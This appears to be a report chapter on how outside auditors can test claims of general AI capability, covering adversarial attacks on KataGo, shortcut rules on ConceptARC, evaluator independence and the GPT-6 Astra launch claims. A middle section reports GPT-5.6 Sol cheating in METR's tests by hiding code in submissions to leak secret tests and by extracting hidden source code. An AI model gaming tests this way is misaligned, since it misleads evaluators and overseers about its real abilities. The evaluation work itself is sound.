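The attacker was not a stronger player than KataGo, since amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. KataGo's creator and other players independently confirmed the weakness, and people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

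These results refute a claim that KataGo handles every position at least as well as an amateur, but not the claim that it beats the best human players in normal games. Although KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. After more training, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with deeper search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

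| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | Never lost to the original attacker | The December 2023 version lost 91% of games at 512 positions per move; the May 2024 version lost 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 42% to the last attacker at 65,536 positions per move; lost 81% to a separately trained one at 512, but only 4% at 4,096 |
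| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker at 512 positions per move | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

Deeper search protected against some attackers, and the defences made successful attacks harder to find. But a system that passes the cases in an audit report may still fail on similar ones. If a developer says it has fixed a failure, the auditor has to search the new version again rather than rerun the old cases.

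Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and KataGo was never meant to be a general system. The experiments support deliberately searching for failures more strongly than they support any conclusion about language models.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model may solve a puzzle with a rule that happens to work only on the examples shown. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested how often models do this. They gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, each built around a simple idea, such as inside and outside, and meant to be easy for people. The models had to state the rule in words as well as produce the answer.

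In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the worked examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle, but Claude chose the second-smallest of the least common colour numbers, which happened to give the right answer.

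When the models saw the grids as numbers and could run Python programs, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved in an earlier study. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Judged on accuracy alone, o3 would have seemed to match people at the reasoning the benchmark was designed to test.

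The human figure is uncertain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap may be much smaller than 20 points. People saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts if they saw only numbers.

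The method also assumes that the model used the rule it stated. In more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the answer matched the stated rule, which supports this assumption but does not prove it. Pairs of human judges agreed on how to classify about 85% of the rules in a sample. The models' rules fell into the same category in all three repeated runs in only 54% to 56% of cases. The percentages therefore describe general tendencies better than how a model solves any particular puzzle.

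The same study also found ability that accuracy scores missed. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 answered 29.2% correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%, and Gemini answered 5.8% correctly but stated the rule for 23.5%. Both models often understood the rule but failed to apply it, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. A fair auditor reports this too, since it would be wrong to claim that the models lacked the ideas.

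A system that solves problems using unintended rules may be just as general as a person, and sometimes more useful. But a rule that relies on arbitrary colour numbers will stop working when someone renumbers the colours. The auditor can test for this by changing the numbers and running the puzzle again, without deciding whether the rule is sufficiently human.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

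Examining records of how a system works can change its score substantially. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

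GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depends on how one counts such attempts.

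| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

An evaluator who saw only whether each submission passed would have obtained the highest figure. That figure is a misleading measure of software skill, because finding the expected answer does not show whether a model can do the work. Counting every such attempt as a failure may therefore underrate the model's skill, even if it is the right choice for an employer who wants to know how often the model does the job as instructed.

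Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated may bias the estimate, because there is no reason to expect that it cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have done honestly. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluator relied to some extent on the developer's own results.

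METR's usual rule was already in place, so readers can see which figure it would normally have reported and need not wonder whether it chose the rule to suit the result. The test may still have been unfair to the model. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A second run with the loopholes closed and the restrictions stated plainly would measure skill more fairly.

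### What each level of access allows

An auditor can refute a claim just by sending the system tasks and reading its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this "black-box" access as the minimum for an audit because it yields evidence about how the actual system behaves. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. Queries can be enough to demonstrate a failure but not to find or explain it, so the two positions are compatible.

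| Access | What an auditor can establish | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | That the system fails repeatedly on certain tasks | Whether its successes came from skill, shortcuts or human help |
| Full records of each run, including tools, files and written reasoning | Whether it copied answers or exploited the test, and where it went wrong | Steps that the records omit, or reasoning that the model did not write down |
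| The model's internals | Which information it represents, and whether changing that information changes its answers | Whether the same mechanism operates on tasks the auditor has not tried |

An auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning needs it to be complete, so the auditor should ask how the developer used it in training. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw written reasoning, which OpenAI said it had not trained against.

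Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish further levels of access between querying a model and having full access to it. With "grey-box" access, an auditor sees some internal values, such as the activity of parts of the network or the probabilities of different answers. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model without copying its weights, which partly addresses the developer's concern about theft. The paper is about safety, but these kinds of access can also help auditors test how a model solves a problem.

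Mondorf and colleagues used internal access to examine how models represent puzzles. Puzzles that shared an operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to cluster together, even when they involved different concepts. The models therefore represented something more general than the individual puzzles, though it was not mainly the concepts the benchmark's designers had in mind. The clusters alone do not show that the models used this information to find the answer. An auditor can test that with concept erasure, a method Tlaie and Farrell describe, by removing the information from the model's internal activity and checking whether the answers change.

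In the Go study, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity differed greatly in a few parts of one layer of the network. Training against the attack changed the same parts, which suggests that these parts are involved in the weakness. But the researchers had found the weakness by playing, and examined the network's activity only afterwards to explain it.

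The auditor's access to the system matters most when the audit finds nothing. A repeatable failure refutes the claim however the auditor found it, but an unsuccessful search supports the claim only if it would probably have found any failure that existed. A week of tightly limited queries gives much less assurance than months with full records and access to the model's internals. The audit report should therefore state how much access, time and computing power the auditor had.

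### Objections to searching for failures

Developers can object that people also fail on contrived cases. Optical illusions, for example, fool nearly everyone, but this doesn't mean that people can't see. The human test in the fifth step addresses much of this objection, because a case that also defeats people does not count against a claim of human-level ability. The Go attack passes this test, since amateurs easily beat the attacking program.

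The comparison still favours people in one respect, because the auditor searches for tasks that exploit the system's weaknesses and then gives those tasks to people, who have different weaknesses. An equal test would search just as hard for tasks that defeat people but not the system, but no one can play thousands of games against a fixed copy of a person. The control can therefore show that the system lacks an ability most people have, but not that people have fewer blind spots overall.

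People also learn to recognize a trick after it has fooled them once or twice, while a frozen program repeats the mistake. If the developer claims that the system learns from experience, an auditor could show it its failures and let it try again. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the second attempt may be more informative than the first.

A more serious objection is that a determined auditor can always find some failure. A bad report that nearly every system would receive is weak evidence, just as a developer's own good results are. An audit is therefore informative only if a system that has the claimed capability has a good chance of passing. The auditor has to set the pass criteria before the search, at a level such a system could meet, and cannot change them afterwards to count whatever turned up as a failure.

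How hard a failure is to find also matters. Tseng and colleagues measure a program's robustness partly by how much computing it takes to train a successful attacker. A failure that a volunteer finds in an afternoon will probably trouble ordinary users. One that takes a large fraction of the computing used to train the system itself may never arise in normal use, but others can easily repeat it once it is published, as human players did with the ring attack.

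An occasional error does not refute a developer's claim of human-level generality, because people also forget things, misread instructions and make arithmetic mistakes. Tseng and colleagues use a suitable standard for Go, calling a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not. For a general system, the equivalent of such a blunder is a kind of task that most people do reliably and the system does not.

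A developer could still answer that the claim allows for a few such gaps. That may be reasonable, but the developer should say before the audit how many gaps the claim allows and how important they can be. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss each failure as an exception, and no audit could refute the claim.

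## What makes an outside checker independent

An outside evaluator can still depend on the developer in ways that bias the result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that professional codes treat an auditor's independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Readers of a claim of general capability learn more by asking who chose the evaluator, who paid, who controlled access to the system, who could delay or stop publication, and what the evaluator and the developer share.

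### How honest evaluators can produce biased results

A developer that chooses its evaluator can raise its score even if nobody cheats. Suppose five honest evaluators use slightly different methods, and their scores for the same system are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the developer can tell from past work which evaluator will score it highest, and hires that one, its expected score is about 3.5 points above the mean. Picking the best of several variants of a system inflates a score in the same way.

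Payment affects the many small decisions in a test. An evaluator has to decide whether to rerun an attempt that crashed, whether an odd answer deserves credit, and how long to keep looking for failures. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may favor the client each time without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

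The developer also decides which version of the system an evaluator sees, for how long, and whether the same evaluator will see the next one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who share non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The planned OpenAI–Microsoft panel had a similar weakness, because OpenAI controlled whether and when the panel reviewed anything.

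A developer's right to block publication makes even good reports less informative. In an earlier example, an undeserving system had a 30% chance of a good report, and one good report raised the probability of the claim from 10% to 26%. If a developer can privately commission three independent reports and release only a good one, an undeserving system has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one. A good report then raises the probability of the claim to only about 14%. Delaying publication does less harm, but a critical report that appears a month after a launch will reach few of the people who read the announcement.

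Shared staff, data or models can bias a result even if the developer doesn't pay the checker. A former employee may share the developer's ideas about what a fair test looks like, and an AI judge may miss the same errors as the system it is judging. An evaluator can also be biased against the developer, for example if its donors or readers want to see AI fail.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

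The causal evidence on how checkers are affected by who chooses and pays them comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper: auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

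Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it usually cost to take the measurements properly.
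3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to take their own readings at a sample of plants from both groups, for comparison with the auditors' readings.

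| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor and a central fund paid |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

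Under the old system, many auditors reported a figure just below the pollution limit, where it was unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest firms.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audit. Almost all of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so an accurate report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of severe punishment. The estimate is sensitive to a few very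 high readings in the comparison group, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the system contributed, because the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect by itself, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor could pocket the higher fee if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still attract customers if they were not randomly assigned.

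### How far the findings apply to AI

The finding most relevant to AI is that the same firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed. A good reputation therefore can't make up for bad terms, so an evaluation report should state who did the work and on what terms.

AI evaluators could also adopt back-checks. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests without saying in advance which ones. If the first evaluator had distorted ten results, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A frozen AI system is in some ways easier to recheck than a factory, whose emissions vary from day to day.

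Other parts of the reform would be harder to copy. Pollution limits are numbers set in law, and two teams can measure the same chimney. There is no agreed measure of generality, so a back-check could confirm a score but not the judgement that the tasks were broad enough. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than there are organisations that can thoroughly test a leading AI system.

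The effect on pollution depended on a regulator that could close a plant. No regulator has similar power over a company that exaggerates how general its system is, so accurate reports might do less to change how developers behave. The auditors in Gujarat also appear to have invented readings, which is a cruder problem than the unconscious bias described above. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors and the effect could weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

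### ARC Prize's rules

ARC Prize takes donations from AI laboratories, including free use of their models, and publishes scores that can help or hurt those laboratories. Its testing policy has rules for most of the ways this could bias a result.

| Part of independence | Rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | ARC Prize decides which systems to test | A company can avoid a test by refusing to sign the data agreement |
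| Payment | ARC Prize names all its donors and gives them no influence over its tests | The policy sets no limit on how much of its income may come from laboratories |
| Access to tasks | Donors get no special access to hidden tasks or future designs | Companies still receive the semi-private tasks when their models take the test |
| Publication | Results appear within 30 days of a model's public release, or of the end of the test if the model is already public, and sponsors cannot demand a delay | There is no deadline for a model that is never released |
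| Shared staff | Board members and staff disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at a laboratory, and stay out of decisions about testing it or publishing its results | Their colleagues still work for an organisation that the laboratory may fund |

The gap in the publication rule could matter for a generality claim, because the public might never learn of a poor score if the developer dropped the preview after testing. ARC Prize reduces this risk by refusing to serve as a development tool, but a publication deadline that ran from the end of every test would remove it.

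A panel of three academics reviews the policy and the scoring methods, but not individual results. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, co-wrote PotARCin, the study in which models used the rules of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles unreliably. Her inclusion is some evidence that ARC Prize did not choose only friendly reviewers. But ARC Prize writes and enforces the policy itself, so the public has to trust ARC Prize to follow it.

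### Developers as funders and customers

OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and ran its own test of o3 on 180 of the problems. At least those problems were therefore not sealed from a company whose models they were meant to test. Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's assurance that it did not train a model on them, although having the problems does not show that it did.

OpenAI's funding evidently did not stop Epoch AI from later publishing a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had announced. A single case cannot rule out subtler effects, such as influence on which kinds of problem the test bank contains. Developer funding would carry much less risk of bias if the evaluator disclosed it from the start and kept all the problems to itself.

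Some companies sell training data to developers and also rank the developers' models. Scale AI does both, and it keeps the questions on its SEAL leaderboard private. Its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that a company in this position has an incentive to write tests that suit its clients, but does not show that Scale AI favoured them.

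The same article describes a simulation of how bias could arise even if everyone acted in good faith. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the expert staff of two data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set of answers. The new models then responded to 805 requests that neither had been trained on, and GPT-4o and Claude judged the responses. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 51% of comparisons, whereas Claude preferred that same model in only 39%.

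The 12-point gap is large enough to change which model appears better. But with only two judges and two trained models, the experiment cannot fully separate a preference for familiar answers from other differences in how the judges score, and human experts may behave differently. The problem is also limited to tests that require judgement, because a program that checks whether a number is correct does not score style.

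ICLR Blogposts suggests that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as financial firms do. Truong and colleagues point to NIST, the US standards institute, as an evaluator with no commercial stake. Any company can enter NIST's face-recognition tests, and all entries run in the same environment. These tests show that a government body can run credible capability tests, but recognising faces is a much narrower task than what a claim of general capability covers.

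### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a protocol in which auditors grade their independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. They designed it for audits of AI agents and audits in which an AI agent does some of the checking.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
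| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system, which supplies its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | The company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody after the record is made, because outside witnesses hold proof of its contents |
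| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component | Nobody, unless they can break the protected hardware that produced the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 overall if it used the audited system's model for its checks. If a company will not say what its technology consists of, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

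The second scale is there because auditors with the same technology tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a share γ of faults escapes every reviewer that uses certain shared components, and each reviewer independently misses any other fault with probability q. The chance that a fault escapes all k reviewers is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Adding reviewers reduces the share of faults missed through independent errors, but not γ, the share that all reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and γ is 4.6%, two reviewers together miss 4.9% and nine miss 4.6%. Two fully independent reviewers would together miss only 1%.

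The 4.6% figure comes from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this figure is an upper limit. The same data also fit a model in which γ is zero and nine reviewers together miss less than 1%. Still, when models grade other models, a large panel of AI judges may add much less assurance than its size suggests.

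Ghanem and Al-Bander also use the model to compare different kinds of audit. For the type of fault that each audit handles worst, an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family finds and reports 9% of faults, while an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof evidence finds and reports 52%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind these percentages, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found. Nobody has measured that chance for a company about to announce AGI, and it could be much lower. The comparison is a reason to consider more than who employs the auditor, but it does not show that internal teams are better.

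The lowest grade can also mislead, so readers need all three. The internal team has an overall grade of 1, but in the model it outperforms an audit that has a 2 on every scale and finds and reports 46% of its worst type of fault.

ARC Prize scores closed models' answers with ordinary software, so there is no AI judge that could share the models' blind spots. But the models run on their developers' servers, and ARC Prize has to trust each developer about which model produced the answers. A secure enclave could help with that problem, but stricter rules on funding would not.

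Genuine evidence can also be incomplete. Auditors following the protocol therefore state, for each important record, whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what they left out, such as a developer's other runs.

### What existing audit schemes cover

The institute AVERI promotes outside audits of leading AI developers. Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, was previously a policy chief at OpenAI. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, defines such an audit as a check of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

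- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. It corresponds to the best current practice.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and examines the company as a whole.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors monitor the company continuously and can rule out significant deception, which is not yet technically or organisationally possible.

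They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, the problem the central fund addressed in Gujarat.

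AVERI has its own interests to disclose. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company. Several people who co-wrote the proposal also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain work from it. These interests don't refute their arguments, but questions about funding apply to people who design audits too.

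Governments have mostly written rules about safety, discrimination and risk management. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access. It also reports that the EU's AI Act requires an external assessment of systems for high-risk uses, such as decisions about loans. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a less strict requirement, with internal assessment in some cases and assessment by an outside body in others. The EU has postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

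Since 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its definition of independence covers who the auditor is, but not shared technology or the quality of the evidence. A British government toolkit published in September 2026 recommends testing by people outside the project team, but doesn't say how independent they must be. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets impartiality rules for organisations that certify how companies manage AI.

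None of these schemes tests a claim of generality, so a company could comply with all of them and announce AGI without any outsider having examined the claim. Their rules on access, conflicts of interest and publication could still serve as models for evaluators who test such claims.

### Are there enough independent experts?

Developers can object that the people who best understand leading AI systems work for the companies that build them, and that few outsiders can afford the computing power to test them. Strict independence rules might leave almost nobody to do the tests. Brundage and colleagues accept part of this objection, since their plan depends on rapid growth in the number of qualified auditors.

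An evaluator can take a developer's advice on settings and technical failures without giving up control of the test. Staffing rules need not exclude everyone with relevant experience. A long waiting period would shut out many people who have recently worked on large models, whereas recusal lets them help test other companies' systems. Organisations that lack a particular skill can subcontract or work together.

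Evaluators' access to computing is mainly a matter of money, and developers can provide it without attaching conditions. ARC Prize accepts free use of models on these terms. A central fund would be better, because no evaluator would depend on one company's goodwill. It could also pay for tests that small organisations cannot afford. ARC Prize, for example, has a spending limit that may prevent it from testing a model at the expensive setting on which the developer bases its claim.

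The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think that better terms would attract more evaluators. It used audit firms that the regulator had already certified, and in both years more firms volunteered than were needed. AI evaluation requires rarer skills, so the supply of evaluators would probably grow more slowly. But claims to have reached AGI are much rarer than factory audits, and a few well-funded teams could check the most important ones without examining every new model.

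Evaluators in a small field may agree about a system largely because they share funders, software and ideas about intelligence. Two teams with different funders and methods would therefore provide better evidence than one team twice the size.

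## The GPT-6 Astra claim taken through the three checks

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days people were calling it AGI. They were not all making the same claim, and some did not define AGI.

### Who said what

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised the subject at a briefing for reporters. Live Science quotes him saying that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

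OpenAI's written claims are narrower. *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the world's most intelligent and claims the best results in computer use, software engineering, science and professional work, among other fields. It also claims that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, so the benchmark has almost no room left to measure improvement. Business Standard notes that the launch materials make no formal claim to AGI.

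On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had already said in March, six months before Astra, that he thought AGI had effectively arrived.

The research firm Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion and gave reasons. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged Astra by criteria Forrester had published in August 2025, so the firm could not have fitted them to the result. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision, so a system can reach that stage without the breadth that a generality claim asserts.

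ARC Prize ran the test behind the 99.9%. Its president, Gregory Kamradt, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", although OpenAI's announcement also quotes him as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The two statements are compatible because matching people at one family of games is a much smaller achievement than matching them in general.

### Two scores on the same hidden games

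ARC Prize tested Astra on its semi-private games with two harnesses, running each at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
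| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At the same level of effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 to 80 points. More reasoning generally made a run cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves to finish a game.

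The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the conversation grows long, it replaces earlier material with a summary, a process called compaction.

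OpenAI had argued for these features five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that in the official harness, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after each move and had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, Sol lost the oldest part too. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

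OpenAI gives no score for either feature alone, so it is unclear which matters more. Astra reached 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none" and it presumably had little reasoning to preserve. An ablation that turned on one feature at a time would settle the question.

### Which score counts?

OpenAI argues that the adapter shows the real system. The company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it uses the same two features in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, so a test without them measures a setup that few customers would choose. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

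ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every API customer could use them. The distinction matters because a specialised harness can hide a failure to generalise. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This concern applies only weakly to Astra, because its adapter worked on games that OpenAI was not supposed to have seen.

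The argument for the Standard harness is that only a shared setup allows fair comparison. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

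Rival models might gain just as much from better harnesses. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% under the official conditions. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports 99.95% for the same model in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, using its own harness, which let the model write programs and search a log of the game. This is a vendor's own result on 25 games, apparently the public ones, so it does not show that Opus 5 equals Astra. But it suggests that comparing one company's model in a good harness with another's in a plain one exaggerates the difference between the models.

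The 99.9% score is better evidence of what OpenAI's full system can do, while the 62.7% score is better evidence of how far the model is ahead of others. A generality claim is about a system, so OpenAI can fairly rely on the higher score as long as it names the harness.

Neither score shows how much Astra benefited from practice on similar games, which developers had had six months to study, or from any leak of semi-private games in earlier tests.

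### Fewer moves than people

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This comparison comes from the max-effort run with the adapter, which scored 98.6%. The headline score of 99.9% comes from a different run. Neither result shows how efficiently Astra plays under the Standard harness.

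Astra's 62.7% may still be higher than an ordinary person would score. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The two figures cover different games, so the comparison is rough.

The benchmark counts moves but not the computing between them. Astra learned the games with less trial and error than most of the people in the comparison, but this does not mean it used fewer resources overall. Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns efficiency in learning, so a person might reasonably want to count both moves and computing.

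### The $10,000 cap

ARC Prize's testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs exceeded this limit. The cheapest cost 73% more than the limit, and the most expensive cost almost five times as much as the limit. Together they cost about $358,500. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* likewise states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free API credits, so it may have spent much less than the calculated amount. But the policy makes no exception for donated computing. The policy allows ARC Prize to change its criteria for choosing systems, but a version of the policy that describes the two Astra harnesses still contains the cap.

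The excess cost shows that ARC Prize made an exception to its published rule for a prominent model, and the developer of another expensive system could reasonably ask for the same treatment. The excess cost does not make the scores wrong.

### Figures that changed after launch

OpenAI's other results became harder to interpret within hours of publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the launch page.

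| Figure | First copy | About three hours later | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

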